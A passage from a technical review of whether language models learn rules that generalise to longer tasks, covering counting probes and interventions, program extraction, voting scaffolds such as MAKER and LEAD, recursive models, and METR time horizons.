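|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account correct, 10 steps | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Whole account correct, 40 steps | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| Whole account correct, 80 steps | 85% | 59% | 85% |
| Step accuracy, steps 1–10 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Step accuracy, steps 71–80 | 99.8% | 89% | 94% |
| Step accuracy, steps 71–80, with all earlier balances corrected | 99.8% | 89% | 99.8% |
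| Whole account correct, 80 steps, with the rules stated | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| Second run of a failed account first goes wrong at the same step | under 1% | 93% | under 1% |

Model A makes independent slips. Its step accuracy is the same early and late, stating the rules makes no difference, and its mistakes occur in different places. The p^n formula fits all three of its whole-account scores and predicts a 50% horizon of about 346 steps.

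Model C has the same whole-account scores as A because its first mistake is no more likely than A's. After that mistake, it goes wrong on about 40% of steps. Correcting the history restores its accuracy, so the later errors are due to self-conditioning. This difference from A would matter if the model were allowed to continue after an error.

Model B has not learned about the fee. Correcting the history does not help, the mistakes recur at the same steps, and stating the rules almost eliminates them. The gap hardly shows in ten-step accounts because they rarely go below zero. Scores decline gradually in longer accounts, and those at 40 and 80 steps pass the squaring check, since 0.76² is 0.58. A tester who looked only at those two scores might well blame accumulated slips.

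None of the three models computes the rule without error, and by Wei's standard none has learned it. But that standard doesn't distinguish a model that fails about one step in 500 from a model that fails whenever an account is overdrawn. Model B's problem is with overdrawn accounts rather than length, so the tester could have found it with a ten-step account that opened with 5 coins.

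## Evidence from inside the network

A rule and a shortcut can give the same answers on short problems, so a tester who sees only the answers has to find a problem on which they differ. A researcher who can examine the network's internal states may be able to tell which of the two it is using before it fails.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They fitted simple predictors to the models' internal states, and copied states from one run into another to see which affected the answer. Each model had learned one of two procedures. Some seemed to merge neighbouring rearrangements, then merge the results, so that each layer doubled the number covered and seven layers were enough for 100. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half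 of the possible arrangements, and then identified the right one among the rest.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then got much worse, but those that only merged rearrangements generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different procedures, and a test within the training range would not have distinguished them. The identification is uncertain because Li and colleagues looked for the traces each procedure should leave, and another procedure might leave the same ones.

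### Two ways to copy

Wen and colleagues describe two procedures for copying a string. A position-based procedure writes the tenth symbol by finding the tenth symbol of the original. A context-based procedure takes a shortcut by finding the last few symbols written in the original and copying the symbol that follows them.

Suppose the string is ABABAC and the context-based procedure matches the last two symbols.

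| Copy so far | Position-based: next symbol | Context-based: passage to find | What follows that passage in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A | AB | A, both times |
| ABA | B | BA | B the first time, C the second |
| ABAB | A | AB | A, both times |
| ABABA | C | BA | B the first time, C the second |

If the context-based procedure always uses the first match, it writes ABABAB… and never reaches C. If it always uses the last match, it writes ABAC and stops. On ABCDEF it makes no mistakes, because no passage occurs twice.

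Repeats are harder to avoid in longer strings. Only 16 different four-bit passages are possible, and a 20-bit string contains 17 passages of that length, so at least one must occur twice. A procedure that matches four symbols can therefore pass many short tests and still fail on longer strings.

Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer whose positional encoding depends only on the distance between tokens, as RoPE does, cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can, up to a length that depends on how large its weights may be. Deeper networks that fail to copy may therefore have learned the wrong procedure.

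To see what training produces, the researchers examined a small two-layer RoPE model trained on strings of 1 to 100 symbols. They plotted its attention maps, which show how much each token draws on every earlier one. In the first layer's map for a 100-symbol string that the model copied wrongly, many tokens drew on the same few markers around the string, such as the line break, which could help the model work out where it was in the string. The map also had diagonal lines, where each token drew on another a fixed distance before it, as a model would need to do to match recent symbols.

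The second layer should have drawn only on the symbol to be copied, but at regular intervals it also gave a lot of weight to wrong symbols nearby. On a string longer than any in training, attention to the markers lost its pattern once the copy passed the training range.

This suggests a mixture of the two procedures, in which the position-based part fails on long strings and the context-based part fails on repetitive ones. But an attention map shows only where information comes from, not whether that information determines the answer, and these maps come from one very small model. For commercial models such as GPT-5.5, the only evidence for a mixture is that they copy less accurately when strings are longer or more repetitive.

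### Reading the count

For each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the token's internal state. A linear readout, or probe, is a formula that estimates some quantity from that list. For counting, it is

estimated count = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where the h's are the numbers in the state and researchers choose the w's and b to fit examples with known counts. With more numbers in the state than counts to learn from, such a formula can fit the examples perfectly even if the state contains nothing useful. Dai and Fan therefore penalised large weights and tested each readout on counts they had left out of the fitting.

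They did this at four depths in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models had to answer without written reasoning. They could read the count at every depth up to each model's counting capacity, with typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items. The errors were smallest in the early layers. The researchers then applied the same readouts to sequences up to 20% longer than the model's capacity. A perfect readout would rise by 1 for each extra item.

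| Layer examined | Models | Change in the readout per extra item |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | five of the six | +0.32 to +0.51 |
| Earliest | gpt-oss-20b | +0.06 |
| Last | all six | −0.33 to −1.69 |

Past the limit, the early layers still carried some information about the size of the count, but in the last layer, longer sequences gave lower readings. No readout gave the exact count more than 11% of the time on these sequences, and the models' own answers were right more often. These results don't show that the models contained the exact count but failed to output it.

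The readouts may have missed something, however, because Dai and Fan fitted them only to shorter sequences, and a network could represent larger counts differently. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) offers some support for this possibility. It tested seven models on counting words in lists, using probes trained on the same range of counts as the test. When a model's answer was wrong, a last-layer probe still recovered the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts. These probes also failed outside their training range. The two studies used different tasks, so the range used to fit the readouts may explain only part of the difference in results.

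*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found a readable count inside all five small models it tested, but only two gave it as their answer. It traced the failure to a single block of the network that overwrites the correct count. In such a case, a wrong answer understates how much of the counting the network has done.

A readout can also look more precise than it is. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that readouts accounted for up to 99.7% of the variation in counts in Qwen3-8B, although the model's answers were often wrong. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 100, even the best of these readouts would typically be off by about 1.6 items.

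Another difficulty is that the count equals the length in a sequence of identical items. Dai and Fan separated the two by mixing the items to be counted with others. They could still fit one readout for the count and another for the length, and the two relied on largely separate features of the state. But the readouts fitted to identical items did not work on the mixed sequences, so those readouts were not measuring a general-purpose counter.

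### Changing the count

Even an accurate readout may pick up information that the model does not use. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they edit the model's internal state and check whether its answer changes.

Dai and Fan first edited the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, by moving it in the direction that the readout associated with a higher or lower count. The answer almost never changed, even after large edits. The count could be read from that state, but the model was not using that signal to produce its answer.

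The researchers then shifted the count signal at every item in the sequence, starting partway through the network. If the model relied entirely on this signal, adding 8 to it would raise the answer by 8.

| Model | Change in the answer per item added to the signal | Expected effect of adding 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.52 | about 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | about 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | about 2 |
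| The other three | 0.07 or less | less than 1 |

In the three models that responded, random edits of the same size at the same layers had little effect or moved the answer in the opposite direction. The researchers tried only four depths, so the other three models may use the count at an untested layer. Past the counting capacity, the edit had almost no effect in any of the six models.

A further experiment tested whether the responsive models keep a running count. The researchers took two sequences, for example one of 20 items and one of 30, and replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items in the first with those from the second. They then added five new items to the first sequence. A model that continues from the transplanted states should answer 35, and one that recounts the items in the text should answer 25. The answer exactly matched the total expected from the transplanted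 states in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Putting a sequence's own states back did not change the answers.

This is fairly good evidence that, on short sequences, these three models carry a count forward from item to item instead of recalling a memorised answer for each length. It doesn't show that their way of counting could work at any length.

It also doesn't show what a model does when it can write out its reasoning. Dai and Fan used the same kind of transplant on Gemma with a task about objects swapping places, and the transplant often changed where the model placed an object. When they turned reasoning on, the model went back through the written swaps and answered correctly in 38 of 39 cases. So a model may use a different procedure when it reasons than when it answers immediately. Experiments like these also require access to a model's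 weights, so outsiders can't run them on closed models such as Claude Opus 4, which counts several times further than any of these six.

### Measuring composition

If a network has learned how "twice" works, its internal state for "jump twice" should depend on its states for "jump" and "twice" in the same way that "walk twice" depends on "walk" and "twice". In January 2026, An and Du, in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, proposed a measure of this called homomorphism error:

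error = average distance between Φ(whole) and Φ(first part) ⋆ Φ(second part).

Here Φ is the network's internal state for a phrase, and ⋆ is a function that researchers train to predict the phrase's state from the states of its parts. A low prediction error is supposed to mean that the network combines parts in a regular way.

Researchers trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN with up to 15 meaningless words inserted, then tested the models on longer commands without such words. As the number of meaningless words rose from 0 to 15, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve based on this error accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy across these amounts of added noise.

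That is weak evidence that the measure predicts generalisation. Accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and the added words could have affected the measure and accuracy separately. The number of added words might have predicted accuracy just as well.

An and Du's error calculation is also a problem because they defined the state of the whole phrase as the average of the states of its parts. A function that receives both parts could get an error of zero by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. A low error therefore need not mean that the network has learned how the parts combine.

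They also trained models with a penalty for high error, and accuracy showed a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023). The penalty may be useful in training, but the improvement doesn't show that it works by making the network more compositional. The test commands were also longer than those in training, so the results don't separate the effect of new combinations from the effect of greater length.

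### Turning a network into a program

The most direct way to find a network's procedure would be to write it out as a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this with small transformers. The method translates the network into a very long program in a version of the programming language RASP, then removes or simplifies every part it can without changing many of the answers. For one network, which found the most common symbol in a string, it reduced a program of more than 16 million lines to three lines.

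The researchers trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the short program matched the network's output on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols.

| Tasks | Networks that worked on longer strings | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | programs extracted for all 8 tasks | none extracted for 3 tasks |
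| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | programs extracted for 9 of 14 languages | none extracted for 3 languages |

The pattern supports the idea that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a simple program. The five languages with no extracted program show that the method can fail on a network that generalises, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a network has no rule.

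One of the extracted programs copies strings in which no symbol repeats, using context-based copying with a passage of one symbol. This procedure is a correct rule for those strings at any length, but it would be a shortcut if the task allowed repeated symbols, because it would fail on strings such as ABABAC.

A short program is much easier to analyse than a network, and it might be possible to prove the program correct at every length. That proof would not automatically apply to the network, because the two can disagree on up to 10% of the inputs tested, and nobody has compared them on inputs longer than 150 symbols. None of the studies described here proves that a trained network follows its rule at every length.

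Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also tried comparing programs with networks only at the training lengths. They could then extract programs from some of the networks that failed on longer strings, but those programs did not necessarily match what the networks did on the longer strings. Evidence gathered from inside a network using only short inputs can therefore overstate what the network has learned, just as a short test can.

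## Long tasks solved with code, tools and decomposition

Most tests so far give a model a problem and score what it writes. But many people now use models through a scaffold, which is software around the model that splits up work, stores results, calls tools or checks answers. A test of the bare model may understate what such a system can do. A model that can't list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle may still write a program that prints them, and a model that loses its place in a long task may do well on each part of it.

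Splitting up a task lets software catch a mistake before the next step depends on it. Splitting does not by itself reduce the number of steps that have to go right. A model that gets one step in a thousand wrong will almost certainly fail somewhere in a million steps, whether it takes them in one answer or in a million separate ones.

### A million moves, one per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. For each move, the software does the following:

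1. It sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
3. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collects replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It passes the winning move and position to the next call.

To see how voting reduces errors, suppose that a model is right 90% of the time, that it always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, and that an answer needs a lead of two votes. The first two votes are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases they cancel out and the race starts again. The right answer therefore wins 81 races out of every 82, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%, at a cost of about 2.4 votes per step. For step accuracy p and a required lead of k votes,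 the chance that the right answer wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

In the next table, a step accuracy of 99.9% is close to what the researchers measured for replies of normal length.

| Lead required | Error rate after voting, if p = 90% | Error rate after voting, if p = 99.9% | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves, if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first reply) | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | almost zero |
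| 2 | 1.2% | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks take few extra votes per step. Voting on long stretches of moves would be far less efficient, because a vote is useful only if every move in the stretch is right. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would write 10,000 correct moves in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts.

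The system made every move correctly and needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues had first estimated the cost of using several models from their prices and their accuracy on a sample of moves. GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial models they considered. In these trials, the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added disks, so these models found a move in a large puzzle about as easy as one in a small puzzle, provided they had to make only that move.

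The voting formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and discarding suspect replies helps bring them closer to independence. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average much. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by reducing the number of steps where the first two replies were both wrong. If mistakes were independent, the whole run should have contained only one or two such steps, but there were many more when the researchers kept long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

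Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the researchers published, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk, when the top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies put disk 13 in different places in the list, which split the wrong votes. If one wrong answer had been more common than the right one, more voting would have made the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

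### When the same step keeps failing

This happened in Checker Jumping, where models consistently got a few moves wrong because they miscopied long runs of identical checkers. Pushkin and Abbé call the result a "no-recovery bottleneck". Once the software accepts a board with an extra checker, every later call starts from that board, and nothing in the prompt shows the error.

Their remedy, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, it asks for two forecasts of eight moves, one starting from the current position and one from the position before it. The software discards the second forecast unless it begins with the move the system has already made. Both forecasts include the disputed move, so each counts as one vote on it. The process repeats until one answer leads by three votes.

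This helps because a move's difficulty can depend on where the model starts. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half of the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One move per call | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
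| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

As the Qwen row shows, LEAD can do worse than simple voting when a puzzle has no move on which the model is usually wrong. It can also use far more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 checkers of each colour, a solution took about 7 million tokens with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's replies agreed on wrong moves so often that the researchers raised the number of replies in the first round from 17 to 70. The average solution then took 43.5 million tokens for only 323 moves.

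Giving a model as little context as possible is not always best. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better writing as many moves as it could before restarting from the latest position than making one move per call without voting.

### Training a model on short calls

In both puzzles, the researchers decided in advance how to divide the task, but a recursive model makes the divisions itself. When it reaches a subproblem, it opens a new call that contains only that subproblem and returns only the answer.

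In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes what a network learns. The task was to evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two six-layer transformers on the same calculations. One read the complete record of the calculation so far, as in an ordinary chain of thought, while the other read only the call in progress. The complete records in training had at most 595 tokens.

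| Length of complete record, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model also stayed accurate when calls were nested deeper than the ten levels in training, while the other model got steadily worse.

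The researchers then planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. On test problems where the two differed, the chain-of-thought model gave that inner value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0%. The recursive model could not see the inner value when it wrote its answer, and it was right 87.3% of the time. Both models had scored 100% on problems like those in training, so a test limited to such problems would not have shown the difference between them.

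The recursive model succeeded on long calculations mainly because each call was no longer than those in training. The network had not become much better at handling long inputs, and its accuracy dropped on the longest problems because some calls were longer than any in training.

Scaffolds for large pretrained models use the same idea. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, describes an experiment by Ben Burtenshaw, who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a recursive scaffold on 32,000-token inputs. The skill carried over to 256,000-token inputs of the same task. In *Reasoning Cache*, a model reasons in rounds and continues each time from a summary. This method let models extend their reasoning to about ten times the lengths in training. The summary gives the model a short text to work from, but later rounds cannot use anything it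 leaves out.

### Who supplies the split

Decomposition works only if someone or something chooses the right parts, passes the right information between them, combines the results correctly and catches bad answers. In the million-move run, people did most of this. They supplied the strategy, made each move a separate step and decided that each call needed only the last move and the current position. Their software also rejected any position with a missing or duplicate disk, but did not check whether moves were legal. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own account, describes the achievement as carrying out a known plan.

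Models can sometimes work out how to divide a task themselves. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini break multiplication problems into smaller ones, solve those and combine the answers, with votes at each stage. With enough votes, the system solved all the tested problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers.

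Zhang and Khattab ran a more varied test in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. They used LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of 500 problems built from connected subproblems that models can solve separately. Their scaffold let GPT-5.2 write and run code and call other copies of a model on parts of a problem.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
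| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

The large gains in chess and logic came partly from programs that solved the problems directly. In mathematics and computer science, the model often tried to search every possibility, and the program timed out. When the model did split a problem into parts, it rarely checked the answers to those parts.

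Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read these attempts and write advice for the model. The advice explained how the problems were structured, worked through an invented example and warned against exhaustive search. The overall score rose to 65.6%. Similar advice generally made GPT-5.2 worse when it worked without the scaffold.

The jump from 50.6% to 65.6% supports the paper's conclusion that people underestimate models by using them badly, since the model's weights did not change. But Claude Code wrote its advice after seeing attempts at the same benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to problems with a different structure. Without that advice, GPT-5.2 often failed to choose a good way to split the problem, which is a limitation of the model itself.

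A system can also split a task sensibly and then combine the parts in the wrong way. Hurley gives an example in which software divides six emails into two chunks:

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Sum of the chunks | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders | Alice, Bob, Alice | Alice, Carol, Bob | | |
| Emails with a link | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Different people who sent an email | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Adding gives the right number of links but counts Alice and Bob twice as senders. Hurley tested whether training a model to use a recursive scaffold made this double-counting more common. In the final comparison, the trained and untrained models double-counted equally often. The question remains open because there were only 13 pairs of tasks and accuracy varied greatly with the random seed.

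The example also shows how a short test can overstate what a system has learned. If all the emails fit in one chunk, there is nothing to add up across chunks, so a system with the wrong combining rule still gives the right answer.

### What the model has learned and what the system can do

A system can have the rule for parity even if the model it uses does not. Suppose a program runs the two-state procedure but asks a model for each new state, giving it only the current state and the next bit. With two states and two bits, there are only four possible questions. If the model always answers these correctly, the system computes parity for strings of any length. The model could have memorised all four answers, and might fail on a 20-bit string by itself. The system still works because the software reads the bits in order, keeps the state and decides when to stop.

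The million-move result is similar, although choosing a move and updating 20 disks takes more than four memorised answers. It shows that GPT-4.1 mini could usually apply a stated strategy once and that the system could apply it a million times, but not that the model could have planned the solution or kept track of it alone. Success is better evidence about the model when it receives only the problem and general-purpose tools, and must itself decide how to split the problem, choose what information to pass on and check the results. Writing a correct program without help would count as this kind of success.

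It is worth testing both the model alone and the model with its scaffold. A firm that processes ledgers through a scaffold needs to know how often the whole system gets a ledger right, and the bare model's score could greatly understate this. Someone who pastes a ledger into a chat window without those tools needs the bare model's score, as does a developer who wants to use the model on a task that nobody yet knows how to divide.

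In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) predicts that the language models people use in the near future will be what we now call scaffolds. If so, tests of bare models will be less informative about the products people use. Those products will still need testing on long problems, because the recursive model did well at several times its training length but failed on almost a quarter of the longest calculations.

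## Whether short tests predict performance on long tasks

People are more likely to need a model to fix a program or run an experiment than to compute parity or move disks between pegs. Such work can take a person hours or days, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests models on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

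### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR then gives the model tools, has it attempt each task six times, and fits a curve of the form

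ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(H / t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

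METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) relays The Information's account of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

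These durations are rough. Before the update, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Correcting one modelling mistake in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

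Difficulty for a model also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A tester who used no tasks longer than 30 minutes could easily have concluded that task length made little difference.

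Even among tasks of similar length, success depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips alone can't explain this pattern, because if each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

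### How a long project differs from a long sweep

METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

By this standard, counting tests of increasing length are not long tasks, because ten people could each count a tenth of the items and add their totals. Even a list of swaps can be split up, since each person could work out where one part of the list sends every object and someone else could combine the results.

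| | Length sweep | METR's long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | repetitions of one operation | time a skilled person needs |
| Steps | nearly identical | varied, and dependent on earlier discoveries |
| Feedback | usually none | error messages and test results |
| Tools | usually none | code and other software |
| Effect of a mistake | usually spoils the answer | the model may notice and fix it |

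A project can be easier than a sweep with far fewer steps, because the model can run a program to count and check its work. It can also be harder, because the model has to decide what to do next. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

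A time horizon can mislead people who apply it to other kinds of work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from AI companies' own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show how much the choice of tasks can matter, but they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

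### Counting capacity and the time horizon

If sweeps and projects differ this much, a model's result on one might not help predict its result on the other. Dai and Fan looked for a connection by comparing counting capacity, the longest run of identical items that a model usually counts exactly, with scores on 66 public benchmarks.

Better models tend to do better at everything, so a simple correlation would not show much. Dai and Fan therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part that a third measure can account for. Their third measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for general capability. The formula is

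partial correlation = (r_ch − r_cg × r_hg) / √((1 − r_cg²) × (1 − r_hg²)),

where c is counting capacity, h is the time horizon, g is general capability, and each r is the correlation between two of them.

As an invented example, suppose general capability correlates at 0.7 with counting and 0.9 with the horizon. If general capability fully explained the link between counting and the horizon, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and their partial correlation would be zero. If they instead correlated at 0.86, the partial correlation would be about 0.74.

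The real partial correlation with METR's horizon was also 0.74, across 24 models. Two other benchmarks had large simple correlations with counting, but their partial correlations were only 0.30 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.07 for Balrog, a set of games.

If 66 benchmarks are screened, about three should pass the usual 5% test by luck. Dai and Fan corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of tests. The correction raised the probability from 0.00005 to 0.0033, so luck in the screening is an unlikely explanation. But the calculation treats the 24 models as independent, and models from one company often share training data and methods.

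Dai and Fan also tested whether counting helps predict the horizons of models from a company left out of the fitting. The capability index alone explained 81% of the variation in horizons, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. When they resampled the models to see how stable the improvement was, they estimated it at 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 30, so counting might add nothing useful.

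The 81% figure is encouraging for short tests. Many of the benchmarks in the index consist of short questions, yet together they rank models well by the length of the tasks the models can complete. But the figure does not show that any one benchmark measures performance on long tasks, or which long tasks a particular model will fail.

Counting performance was much less closely related to scores on individual tests of knowledge and coding. Its simple correlation was 0.24 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.60, but general capability explained it.

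The low correlation with SWE-bench is hard to reconcile with the idea that counting measures an ability needed for software work, because METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks. Perhaps the ability matters only in longer projects. The result does show that counting is not a general predictor of coding skill.

Model size could also explain part of the connection with METR's horizon. Counting capacity had a correlation of 0.69 with total parameter count across the 103 models whose sizes are public. Larger models might both count further and complete longer projects, without either ability helping the other. The capability index should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

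Improvements in counting also can't account for most of the recent growth in time horizons. Median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold between the models released in 2023 and those released in 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which is almost a 50-fold increase every three years. The comparison is loose, because Dai and Fan tested many small models and METR concentrates on leading ones, but the gap is very large.

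### How often real code needs harder state tracking

StateBench uses invented sequences of updates, so its results matter more for software if real programs contain the same kinds of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares StateBench with CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The comparison uses sensitivity, which is the number of steps at which changing a variable could still change the answer. The researchers wrote out every loop as separate steps before counting.

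If a loop over 100 numbers runs `total = total + x` at each step, changing the total at any step changes the result. If it runs `last = x` instead, changing `last` affects the result only at the final step, because each step overwrites the previous value.

CruxEval contains many functions near each of these extremes. In theory, the sensitivity of the updates at levels 3 and 4 grows in proportion to the number of steps, while at levels 1 and 2 it grows more slowly. The researchers conclude that understanding real code often requires the harder kinds of tracking.

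This is suggestive, but the theory describes how sensitivity grows as a problem gets longer, and a single short function gives only one value for sensitivity. A function that trims text, capitalises it and adds a full stop is sensitive at every step, even though it has nothing like a counter or a swap. The functions are also short, so they don't show whether programmers often need to follow thousands of such updates. The researchers leave open how often the harder kinds arise outside code and how much they matter in practice.

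### Invented and real tasks side by side

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested models on invented puzzles and on material from real projects, using inputs of the same lengths. Six of the benchmark's twelve tasks involve state tracking.

| Task | Material | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Cup swapping | invented | where the balls are after many swaps |
| Coins | invented | how many coins each pile holds |
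| Order book | invented | how many shares a new order would trade, and at what price |
| Model development | invented | the next useful command in a machine-learning project |
| Code tracking | real | a few lines of a file after many edits |
| Commit reordering | real | which two consecutive edits are in the wrong order |

The other six tasks ask models to learn a pattern from examples, such as a chess player's style. With inputs of about 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models were nearly perfect at finding stated facts, but often did no better than simple guessing on the cups, coins and order book tasks. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models' scores on LEAPS tasks fell by as much as 80%, while their scores at finding facts hardly changed.

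Yen and colleagues then correlated scores on the tasks across 23 models, at 96,000 tokens. Most of the state-tracking tasks had moderately strong correlations with each other, so scores on invented tasks can help predict how well models follow edits to real code. But cup swapping, the task most like a length sweep, had little correlation with any other task.

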